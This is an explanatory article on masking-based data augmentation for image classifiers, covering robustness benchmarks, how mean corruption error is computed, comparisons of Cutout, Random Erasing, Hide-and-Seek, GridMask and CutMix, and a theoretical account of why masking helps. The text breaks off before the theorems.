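# Masking parts of training images for robustness under distribution shift, compared with adversarial training

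## What robustness means for an image classifier and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numbers. Such a network can be very accurate on new photographs that resemble its training photographs and still fail when the picture is noisy, half covered or a drawing. Researchers call any systematic difference between the training images and later ones a distribution shift, and they loosely call a classifier robust if it stays accurate despite one.

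Masking and adversarial training both change the training images to try to make the classifier more robust. Masking deletes or replaces a region of an image. Adversarial training makes a small change to the whole image, chosen to raise the model's loss as much as possible. Whether either method works depends heavily on what one measures, and papers in this area often use the word "robustness" for different measurements.

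### Training on average loss

Training starts from *n* labelled images. For each image the network produces a probability for every label, and a loss function turns the mismatch between that output and the correct label into a single number, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ, a little at a time, to make the average of these numbers small:

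$$\text{average loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the network, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its label and $L$ the loss. This procedure assumes that training and test images come independently from the same distribution (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images from this distribution that the model classifies correctly, and clean error is the share it misclassifies.

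Most training also uses data augmentation, in which the program randomly changes each training image in a way that should keep its label correct. The usual changes are flipping the image left to right and cropping it. Augmentation adds variety to the training images without anyone having to collect or label more. Masking is a drastic form of augmentation. Adversarial training is similar, but its changes depend on the current state of the network.

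Clean accuracy does not measure how a network performs on kinds of images that the training set lacks. If most training photographs of cows have grass behind them, the network can lower its loss by relying on the grass. Clean accuracy will not reveal this, because the test photographs have grass in them too. The network can also rely on fine texture, which is a good guide to the label in sharp photographs but disappears in blurred ones. The resulting drop in accuracy can be large. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites error rates for then-modern networks of 22% on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 64% on artificially damaged copies.

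Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 78 ordinarily trained networks on ImageNet's test set and on a newly collected set of similar photographs. Every network did worse on the new photographs, but clean accuracy, measured on the original test set, predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. A method that raises clean accuracy will therefore often raise accuracy under a mild shift too, which makes it harder to isolate the method's effect on robustness.

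### Four kinds of test

Common corruptions are synthetic damage, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that a program applies to test images without reference to the classifier. Corruption error is the share of damaged images that the classifier gets wrong, averaged over many types of damage.

Occlusion tests cover part of each image, and occlusion error is the share of these covered images that the classifier gets wrong. In *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) cover the centre of each image with a black square half the image's width, which hides a quarter of the area and probably a much larger share of the object. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023) instead reports accuracy with randomly masked patches of 16 by 16 pixels, at mask ratios from 0 to 100%. Occlusion needs a separate test because the standard ImageNet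 corruption benchmark includes no occlusions, rotations or translations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

A natural shift occurs when someone collects different pictures of the same classes without altering them. Among the sets of this kind for ImageNet, Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2, which repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs; ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs its makers kept because a standard network misclassified them. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 paintings, embroideries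 and other renditions of 200 classes.

Adversarial attacks are worst-case tests. The attacker knows the classifier and searches separately for a change to each image, no larger than ε (the perturbation radius), that produces a wrong label. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Chun and colleagues use ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. A stronger attack may find failures that this one misses, so accuracy under a one-step attack is best read as an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

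The tests differ widely in difficulty. Chun and colleagues trained a large network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its error was 16.5% on clean images, 45.1% on corrupted ones, 72.2% with the black square and 84.2% under attack. A model that does well on one test also may not do well on another. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic damage often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. This is a reason to be suspicious of any claim of robustness that rests on corruptions alone.

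### The corruption benchmarks

Most of the numbers in the dispute over masking and adversarial training come from three datasets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced: ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Each takes the test images of an existing dataset and applies 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
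- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. The two CIFAR sets each start from 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet-C starts from 50,000 larger photographs, so it contains 3.75 million images.

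Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, and ask researchers who do so to state it. Mu and Gilmer (2019) show why in *MNIST-C*, a similar benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. When they trained a network on all 31 of their candidate corruptions, its mean accuracy on them rose to 98.0%. When they left one corruption out of training and tested on it, accuracy rose on average only from 90.4% to 91.7%, which suggests that the 98.0% mostly reflects training on the test corruptions. Occlusion tests raise a similar worry, because a network trained on images with blank squares has already seen something very close to the black-square test.

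The three datasets are old for the field, but *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (July 2026), a survey, still treats them as standard. *LAION-C* (2025) objects that they no longer measure the same thing for models trained on images scraped from the web, because those images already include plenty of blur and JPEG damage. High scores by those models may reflect earlier exposure. The objection is much weaker for networks trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet photographs, as in most experiments that compare masking with adversarial training.

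### Mean corruption error

A raw average over corruptions gives most weight to the ones that cause the most errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error of a model *f*, relative to AlexNet, is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

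and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of $CE_c$ over the 15 corruptions. Papers usually multiply it by 100. AlexNet then scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do as the reference. That is fair as long as everyone uses the same one, but many later papers divide by their own baseline's error instead. An example with two corruptions shows why this is a problem. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise and 56.5% of images with altered brightness. ResNet-50, a later network that many studies use as their baseline, misclassifies about 71% and 32% (calculated from its published corruption errors). Suppose a ResNet-50 trained by a new method has hypothetical error rates of 60% and 38%.

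| | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | New method error | ResNet-50 ÷ AlexNet | New method ÷ AlexNet | New method ÷ ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 60% | 80.1 | 67.7 | 84.5 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 38% | 56.6 | 67.3 | 118.8 |
| mCE over the two | | | | 68.4 | 67.5 | 101.6 |

The new method scores slightly better than the study's own baseline, a ResNet-50, when errors are divided by AlexNet's (67.5 against 68.4), but slightly worse when they are divided by the baseline's (101.6 against 100). The predictions are identical in both cases. ResNet-50 makes few errors on brightness, so dividing by its errors gives more weight to the six points the new method loses there. Converting one figure into the other requires the separate errors for each corruption, because the ratio between the two reference models' errors varies from corruption to corruption.

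*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of figure for a method that adds noise to one square of each training image. The paper's ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.753 relative to AlexNet and 1.00 relative to itself, while the method scores 0.714 and 0.872. The improvement is about 5% on the first measure and 13% on the second. Part of this difference arises because the second measure covers only 12 corruptions and leaves out a round of JPEG compression applied to the published ImageNet-C files.

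Papers use "mCE" even less consistently on the CIFAR sets. In one paper, Chun and colleagues use it for both a plain average of error rates on CIFAR-100-C and the AlexNet ratio on ImageNet-C. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) also uses it for a plain average, and *AugRmixAT* (2022) averages over 19 corruptions, including four extras that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. mCE values from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the reference model, the list of corruptions and the compression.

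### Accuracy under shift and the drop from clean accuracy

Models tested on the same shifted images can be ranked by their accuracy on those images or by how far their accuracy falls from its clean level. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

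A network can make fewer errors than another on corrupted images even though corruption raises its error rate more. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this increase with relative mean corruption error (relative mCE), which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than AlexNet, 76.7 against 100, but a higher relative mCE, 105 against 100. Under Gaussian noise, for instance, ResNet-50's error rises about 47 points from a clean level of 23.9%, while AlexNet's rises 45 points from 43.5%. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for classifying noisy photographs because it is wrong less often.

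Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness purely as consistency, and accept that a model which does badly on both sets counts as robust. On that definition a classifier that guesses at random is perfectly robust, which seems a good reason not to use the drop alone. But accuracy under shift has a weakness too: it gives a method credit for robustness when all the method did was to make a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy across ordinary models. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the prediction:

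$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

They say a useful method should have positive ρ and raise accuracy on shifted data compared with the same network without the method. The second condition excludes methods that look robust only because they lower clean accuracy.

Most papers on masking and adversarial training do not report ρ, but many report both clean and shifted accuracy, so readers can at least see how much of one was traded for the other. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training with a small radius raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 82.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 95.1% to 93.3%. Mu and Gilmer found the opposite effect on their damaged digits, where three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many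 errors as an ordinary one. Neither result settles whether adversarial training "improves robustness", and single results about masking will not settle it for masking either. The evidence can show which training method raises which of these measures, and how much clean accuracy is lost.

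## How masking methods alter a training image

To mask a training image, a program has to decide which pixels to cover, what to put in their place and what label to give the result. A single formula describes all five of the main methods. Let *x* be the image, *f* the fill, and *M* a grid of ones and zeros with one entry per pixel. The altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot f$$

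where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The image keeps its own pixels where *M* is 1 and takes the fill where *M* is 0. The program draws a new *M* each time the image comes up, so over many epochs (passes through the training set) the network sees the same photograph with different parts missing. Test images stay whole.

All five methods cover connected blocks rather than scattered pixels. A single missing pixel hides very little, because its neighbours carry almost the same information. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) tried deleting scattered pixels in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, but accuracy did not improve, and it fell quickly as they deleted more.

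### Cutout and Random Erasing

DeVries and Taylor (2017) introduced Cutout, the simplest of the five methods, in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. It sets a fixed-size square centred on a random pixel to zero and keeps the label. Because DeVries and Taylor first shift the pixel values so that their average over the dataset is zero, the square has the dataset's average colour rather than black.

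The centre can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the square often hangs over the edge and covers nothing. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, DeVries and Taylor use a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A square that lies wholly inside the image covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, or 25%. The average is lower. Take the horizontal direction first, and number the possible centres from 0 to 31. With the centre at 0, only 8 of the square's 16 columns lie inside the image; at 1 there are 9, and so on. From 8 to 24 all 16 columns fit, and after that the number falls again, to 9 at position 31. The average width is therefore

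$$\frac{(8 + 9 + \dots + 15) + 17 \times 16 + (15 + 14 + \dots + 9)}{32} = \frac{92 + 272 + 84}{32} = 14$$

The height of the masked area also averages 14 pixels. The program draws the square's horizontal and vertical positions independently, so the average area is 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, or 19% of the image. Only about 28% of the squares lie entirely within the image, and one centred on a corner pixel may cover as little as 6% of it.

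DeVries and Taylor call this overhang critical to good performance, and suggest that the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible. They got similar accuracy by keeping the whole square inside the image but applying it only half the time. Two papers that both report "16 by 16 Cutout" may therefore hide different shares of the pixels, averaging 19% with the overhang and 12.5% with the alternative.

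As the side of the Cutout square increased, accuracy on held-out training images rose and then fell, eventually below the accuracy without Cutout. DeVries and Taylor chose a side of 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 for CIFAR-100. They think the smaller square suits CIFAR-100 because a network can tell some of its classes apart, such as its five kinds of tree, only by details that a large square would often hide.

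Random Erasing appeared in the same month as Cutout and differs mainly in drawing more things at random. With its usual settings, the program works as follows:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image unchanged and stop.
2. Draw the area of a rectangle, between 2% and 40% of the image, and its ratio of height to width, between 0.3 and about 3.3.
3. Draw a position for its top left corner. If the rectangle does not fit inside the image, go back to step 2.
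4. Give every pixel in the rectangle its own random value from 0 to 255, and keep the label.

If step 2 draws an area of 20% and a ratio of 2 for a CIFAR image, the rectangle is about 20 pixels high and 10 wide. Large rectangles fail to fit more often than small ones, so the average area of the rectangles the program uses is somewhat below 21%, the midpoint of the range.

Zhong and colleagues also compared ways to fill the erased rectangle, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Random values and the average colour did about equally well, and both did better than solid black or solid white. All four beat training without erasing. These fills completely replace the original content of the rectangle, whereas Patch Gaussian adds noise on top of the content and leaves it partly visible.

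### Hide-and-Seek and GridMask

A single rectangle can cover the whole object or miss it completely. Two other methods use a grid to spread the deleted area over the image.

In *Hide-and-Seek* (2018), Singh, Yu and colleagues divide the image into square cells and hide each cell independently, usually with probability 0.5. A 224 by 224 photograph might have 16 cells of 56 by 56 pixels, with about eight hidden. Unlike a single rectangle, this can hide a dog's head and hind legs while leaving its body visible. For classification, Singh and colleagues show the network the full image half the time, because they found that it needs to see all the parts together often. Their cells are 8 pixels wide on CIFAR and 16, 32, 44 or 56 pixels wide on ImageNet, where the width is chosen separately for each image.

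They also give a reason for filling with the average colour. The first layer of a convolutional network, the kind of network in all these experiments, slides small filters over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i \cdot x_i$ of the pixel colours $x_i$ beneath it. Inside a hidden cell, where every pixel has the same colour *v*, the sum is $\sum_i w_i \cdot v$. Test images have no hidden cells, so a badly chosen *v* would train the later layers on filter outputs that are systematically too high or too low. If *v* is μ, the average colour over all the training pixels, then

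$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i \cdot x_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mu$$

and the output in a hidden cell equals the average output in a visible region. The argument equates only the averages. A flat cell gives the same output every time, whereas real image content varies, so the network can still tell hidden cells from visible ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *GridMask Data Augmentation*, object that independent draws can still hide a whole object, or none of it, by chance. GridMask therefore deletes squares at regular intervals. The program tiles the image with units of side *d* and deletes one square of side (1 − *r*)*d* from each unit. The share of the image that remains is

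$$k = 1 - (1 - r)^2 = 2r - r^2$$

Chen and colleagues chose *r* = 0.6 for ImageNet and *r* = 0.4 for CIFAR-10, which by this formula delete 16% and 36% of the image. Their paper also gives the side of the deleted square as *r* × *d*, but that contradicts the formula for *k* and their remark that a larger *r* keeps more of the image. The program draws *d* from a range and shifts the pattern by a random amount, so the squares can fall anywhere. The probability of masking an image starts at zero and rises steadily to 0.8 at epoch 240 of 300.

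To support GridMask's regular pattern, Chen and colleagues simulated 100,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, each with an object between 40 and 160 pixels in size. They counted a mask as a failure if it removed, or left intact, at least 99% of the object. When each method deleted a quarter of the image, GridMask failed less often than Hide-and-Seek or a version of Cutout with several squares, and its advantage grew with the size of the squares. This result concerns geometry under assumed object sizes and does not show that avoiding such failures is what raises accuracy.

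The name "grid masking" does not always refer to the same algorithm. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) makes occluded test images with a grid masking method that it describes as inspired by GridMask. But its code covers randomly selected grid cells, which is closer to Hide-and-Seek.

### CutMix

The four methods above all fill part of each training image with pixels that carry no information. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) consider this wasteful and fill that part with a patch from another training image. The label must also change, because the image now shows parts of two things.

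The program takes two images, A and B, with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, and draws a number λ uniformly between 0 and 1. It picks a rectangle with the same proportions as the image, of width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image. It then copies the contents of that rectangle from B into the same place in A. The new label is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1 - \lambda) y_B$$

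Suppose A is a cat, B is a dog, and the rectangle covers a quarter of the image. Then 1 − λ = 0.25, and each side of the rectangle is √0.25 = 0.5 times the corresponding side of the image, so the rectangle is 16 by 16 pixels on a CIFAR photograph. The label becomes 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. The usual loss is lowest on this image when the network gives "cat" a probability of 75% and "dog" 25%. If the rectangle extends past the edge of the image, the program has to recompute the weights from the area it actually pasted, or they won't match the picture.

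Most of CutMix's gain depends on mixing the labels as well as the images. Yun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a large network, on CIFAR-100. Its error was 16.45% without CutMix and 14.47% with it. When they gave each mixed image only the label of the larger part, the error was 15.89%, so more than two thirds of the improvement disappeared. Weighting the two labels equally, regardless of area, gave 15.17%. Using a rectangle that was always a quarter of the image gave 14.97%, so varying the size also helps a little.

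| Method | Shape of the covered area | Share of an altered image | Fill | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | one square, may overhang the edge | 19% on average (16 by 16 square on CIFAR-10) | average colour | unchanged |
| Random Erasing | one rectangle inside the image | drawn between 2% and 40% | random pixel values | unchanged |
| Hide-and-Seek | randomly chosen grid cells | about 50% on average | average colour | unchanged |
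| GridMask | regularly spaced squares | 16% on ImageNet, 36% on CIFAR-10 | zero after normalisation | unchanged |
| CutMix | one rectangle with the image's proportions | drawn between 0 and 100% | same region of another image | mixed by area |

### Clean accuracy in the original papers

Each of the five papers reports that its method raised clean accuracy. The table gives one or two results from each. WideResNet has fewer but wider layers than the usual ResNet. All the baselines already use random crops, and nearly all use random flips.

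| Method and year | Network | Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout, 2017 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.13% | 96.92% | 0.79 |
| Cutout, 2017 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.20% | 81.59% | 0.39 |
| Random Erasing, 2017 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.20% | 96.92% | 0.72 |
| Random Erasing, 2017 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.51% | 82.27% | 0.76 |
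| Hide-and-Seek, 2018 | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 94.87% | 95.53% | 0.66 |
| Hide-and-Seek, 2018 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.15% | 77.20% | 1.05 |
| CutMix, 2019 | PyramidNet-200 | CIFAR-100 | 83.55% | 85.53% | 1.98 |
| CutMix, 2019 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.32% | 78.60% | 2.28 |
| GridMask, 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.13% | 97.24% | 1.11 |
| GridMask, 2020 | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.5% | 77.9% | 1.4 |

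Cutout's gain of 0.79 points on CIFAR-10 removes about a fifth of the errors, because few remain on that dataset. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported. DeVries and Taylor average most of their results over five runs, as do Zhong and colleagues, who found an improvement with each of 13 networks on both CIFAR datasets.

The ranking is much less certain, because training length and the care taken in tuning rival methods differ between papers. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues compare their own result after 300 epochs with the 77.2% that Singh and colleagues published for Hide-and-Seek after 160. Yun and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point during training, which raises every method's score somewhat. They also found that Cutout slightly raised PyramidNet-200's error on CIFAR-100, from 16.45% to 16.53%. But they used a 16 by 16 hole, and DeVries and Taylor had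 found 8 by 8 to be best on that dataset, though with a different network. On CIFAR-10, where 16 by 16 was the recommended size, Cutout lowered PyramidNet-200's error from 3.85% to 3.10%, not far from CutMix's 2.88%.

### Choosing where to mask

All five methods choose the mask's location at random. DeVries and Taylor first tried a targeted version. After each epoch, they stored a map of where the network had responded most strongly to each image, and in the next epoch they covered the areas where the response was above average. In animals and vehicles, these were often heads, legs or wheels. The targeted version worked well, but a random square worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting.

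Later methods mostly try to spare the informative parts of an image or, when mixing images, to paste a piece that contains some. Many use a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much a small change to it would affect the network's loss or output. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) uses one to choose a patch that shows part of an object and not just background. It reports ImageNet errors of 21.26% with ResNet-50 and 20.09% with the deeper ResNet-101, compared with the 21.40% and 20.17% that Yun and colleagues reported for ordinary CutMix. Differences of about a tenth of a point between separate papers are too small to count as evidence that saliency helps. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) solves an optimisation problem for each mixture to set the mask's shape and move salient content so that less of it is lost. It reports better accuracy than earlier mixing methods,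 but the optimisation takes time.

*KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses saliency to find the important region of each image and protects it while Cutout or another augmentation alters the rest. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the error of Cutout from 4.4% to 3.9% for a 16 by 16 square, and from 5.1% to 4.4% for a 24 by 24 square. With an 8 by 8 square, the error rose slightly, from 4.7% to 4.9%. This pattern makes sense if the benefit comes from not hiding the whole object, since a small square rarely covers all of it.

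Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a more recent method of this kind in *IPF-RDA*. They argue that saliency maps are a poor guide to what decides the label, because when an adversarial attack changed the network's answer, the map changed by less than 1% for over 98% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They instead use an attack to find the important pixels. Before training, a program searches each image for a small change, to as few pixels as possible, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the change involves about 16% of the pixels on average. A pixel scores highly if a very small change to it is enough, and a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. The networks do not train on the attacked images, which serve only to locate the important pixels.

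The next step depends on the masking method. For Cutout and Random Erasing, the program redraws the hole until the region it covers scores no higher than a threshold that 60% of regions of that size fall below. For Hide-and-Seek and GridMask, it masks the image as usual and then restores one region that scores above the threshold. For CutMix, it pastes over a low-scoring region of A and weights the two labels by importance instead of area. If the pasted quarter of the dog photograph contains only sky, "dog" gets a weight close to zero rather than 0.25.

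Yang and colleagues report an improvement for all five methods. Many of their unprotected figures come from older papers with shorter training, which exaggerates the benefit. Their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 avoid this problem, because they trained all of these networks themselves, with the same settings and three runs each:

| Method | Error, ordinary version | Error, protected version | Reduction in points |
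|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 22.59% | – | – |
| Random Erasing | 22.21% | 20.89% | 1.32 |
| GridMask | 21.62% | 20.13% | 1.49 |
| Cutout | 21.38% | 18.85% | 2.53 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 21.24% | 18.63% | 2.61 |
| CutMix | 18.66% | 17.37% | 1.29 |

The errors of the ordinary versions can also be used to check the original papers' results. CutMix has a clearly lower error than the others, the four methods that delete pixels are within one percentage point of one another, and GridMask does not have the lead that Chen and colleagues reported. Masking can also increase error. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured errors of 24.03% for Random Erasing and 24.77% for GridMask, compared with 22.46% without masking (a figure they took from DeVries and Taylor).

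Protecting important pixels probably improves clean accuracy, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. For protected Cutout with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report errors of 3.14%, 3.22% and 3.58% in different comparisons, a spread as large as many of the gains in this literature. They also compared their method of finding important pixels with an ordinary saliency map, and got errors of 3.18% and 3.52% respectively. The 3.18% matches their result for protected TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation such as a rotation or a colour change, so this comparison apparently didn't test masking. Unprotected TrivialAugment had an error of 3.23%, so if the match is not a coincidence, protecting the pixels chosen by the saliency map was worse than protecting none.

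Protecting informative regions can also conflict with the original purpose of masking. Singh and colleagues hide patches so that a dog's face will sometimes be missing and the network has to learn the legs and tail. A method that always spares the face removes those examples, which may improve clean accuracy but reduce accuracy on occluded images. Yang and colleagues' results do not settle this, since the gains above are all in clean accuracy and "robust" in their title refers to augmentation that does less damage to informative pixels.

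### Computing cost and current use

Training with any of the five methods takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training. The network processes the same number of images of the same size, and the only extra work is drawing a few random numbers and overwriting some pixels. DeVries and Taylor mask images on the CPU while the GPU trains the network on the previous images, so this adds almost no time. Yun and colleagues describe the overhead of CutMix as negligible.

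However, Yun and colleagues found that Cutout, Mixup and CutMix all need more epochs to converge, so they trained every network for 300. Someone who would otherwise have stopped after 100 would use three times as much compute, even though each epoch takes the same amount.

Methods that choose where to mask require more computation. Yang and colleagues' search for important pixels takes 2.5 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, compared with 4.3 processor-hours to train a ResNet-18 and 21.4 to train a WideResNet-28-10. The search runs only once per dataset, after which protected Cutout adds at most 1.4% to the training time. On their hardware, an epoch took 42 seconds with their method and 73 with Puzzle Mix. Including the search, a single training run of 300 epochs takes about 6 hours with either method, so theirs saves time over Puzzle Mix only when someone trains several networks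 on the same images.

In 2025, Yang and colleagues included all five methods in a list of ten that they describe as commonly used. They name Cutout, Random Erasing and Hide-and-Seek as the most common in person re-identification, where a program has to recognise the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. Masking is also often combined with other augmentations. For example, AutoAugment, which searches automatically for a good combination of operations such as rotations and colour changes, was originally used together with Cutout. Chen and colleagues tested the two separately and together on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and found an accuracy of 96.07% for AutoAugment alone, 96.25% for Cutout alone and 96.51% for both. The gains overlap a good deal, so a network that already trains with strong augmentation will probably gain less from masking than the original papers report.

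## Why hiding part of an image can raise clean accuracy

It is not obvious why masking should raise clean accuracy, since it removes information from the training images and the test images are whole. DeVries and Taylor suggested that a network trained on partly hidden images cannot rely on a few prominent cues and has to use more of the picture. On the CIFAR-10 test images, they found more strong responses in the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 trained with Cutout than in those of one trained without it. They took this as a sign that the Cutout network was using a wider variety of features. The result is suggestive, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training would ignore useful features.

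A network can fit a training image by learning a feature that goes with its label, such as a cat's tail, or by memorising an accidental detail, such as the sofa the cat is lying on. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) prove, for a simplified network and simplified images, that ordinary training memorises the detail if the feature is too rare, and that Cutout helps because it sometimes hides the detail.

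### Images made of features and noise

In the model, an image consists of *P* patches, each a list of *d* numbers, and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability (cat or dog, say). There are three kinds of patch:

- One patch holds a feature, a fixed pattern that occurs only with one label. Each class has several features, and feature *k* appears with probability $\rho_k$.
- One patch holds dominant noise, which is strong, random and unrelated to the label. It also contains a faint copy of a common feature, taken from either class with equal probability.
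- All the other patches hold background noise, which is random too but weaker.

Oh and Yun sort the features into common, rare and extremely rare. These labels are relative, since even an extremely rare feature appears in a fair number of training images. In their simulation, the three frequencies are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

The network has just two filters, $w_1$ and $w_{-1}$, and computes

$$f(X) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi\big(\langle w_1, x_p\rangle\big) - \sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi\big(\langle w_{-1}, x_p\rangle\big)$$

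Here $x_p$ is patch *p*, and $\langle w, x_p\rangle$ measures how well the patch matches a filter $w$. The function φ keeps large positive matches almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Each patch adds its own contribution to *f*, and the network predicts +1 if *f* is positive and −1 otherwise.

### Why ordinary training memorises noise

At each training step, every image that the network has not yet fitted moves the filters towards its own patches. The network therefore learns a feature at a speed roughly proportional to the number of images that contain it. A noise patch occurs in only one image, but the network learns it faster when the noise is stronger. If each of the patch's *d* values has standard deviation σ, this speed is roughly proportional to $\sigma^2 d$.

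Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and noise strengths so that these speeds differ widely, in the following order:

common features ≫ dominant noise ≫ rare features ≫ background noise ≫ extremely rare features

Ordinary training then goes through three phases:

1. The network quickly learns the common features and fits the images that contain them.
2. The other images still have a high loss. The network fits them by memorising their dominant noise, because that is faster than learning their features.
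3. The loss is now small on every training image. Its gradient, which drives further learning, is small too, and the network never gets round to the rare features.

Training for longer does not help. Oh and Yun prove that the rare features remain unlearned even when the number of steps is any fixed power of *d*.

The resulting network classifies every training image correctly. But a new picture of a cat's tail shows a different sofa, so having memorized the old one doesn't help. The faint common feature in the dominant noise patch mostly determines the output. That feature belongs to the right class half the time, so the network does no better than chance on images with features it has not learned.

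### What Cutout and CutMix change

In this model, Cutout sets a fixed number of randomly chosen patches to zero, always fewer than half. Suppose an image has eight patches and Cutout hides two, which the assumptions allow. Six of the 28 possible pairs include the dominant noise (the sofa) but not the feature (the tail), so about 21% of the altered copies show the tail without the sofa. The network learns the tail from these copies because only background noise remains beside it, and the network learns a rare feature faster than it memorises background noise.

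Cutout does not work for the extremely rare features, which the model learns even more slowly than background noise. It would have to hide all six background patches as well as the dominant one, but it hides only two patches in total.

CutMix works differently. Oh and Yun show that its loss is lowest when all patches of all training images with the same label contribute equally to the output. For example, two mixtures of the same cat and dog photographs might each take four of their eight patches from the cat, so that both have the label "half cat, half dog". If the network recognises the cat only by its face, it gives too high a cat score to a mixture that includes the face and too low a score to one that doesn't. If every patch contributes equally, both mixtures get the same intermediate score. Training includes mixtures of every kind, so equal contributions give the lowest average loss.

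In the proof, the loss is convex in the patches' contributions, though not in the filters themselves. It therefore has no separate local minima when viewed as a function of those contributions, which lets Oh and Yun describe its minimum exactly. Because the contributions are spread evenly across patches at this minimum, the network learns each feature, however rare, but also memorises noise. This does no harm in the model, where noise from the training images does not recur in new ones, but Oh and Yun warn that it could lower accuracy on real photographs.

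Oh and Yun think that CutMix and Mixup work in different ways. Earlier theoretical work traced the benefit of Mixup to the start of training, but in Oh and Yun's analysis and simulation, CutMix learns extremely rare features late in training.

### The three theorems and a worked example

The theorems hold with high probability when *d* is large, apart from a very small error term. All three methods fit the original training images perfectly, but their accuracy on new images from the same distribution differs:

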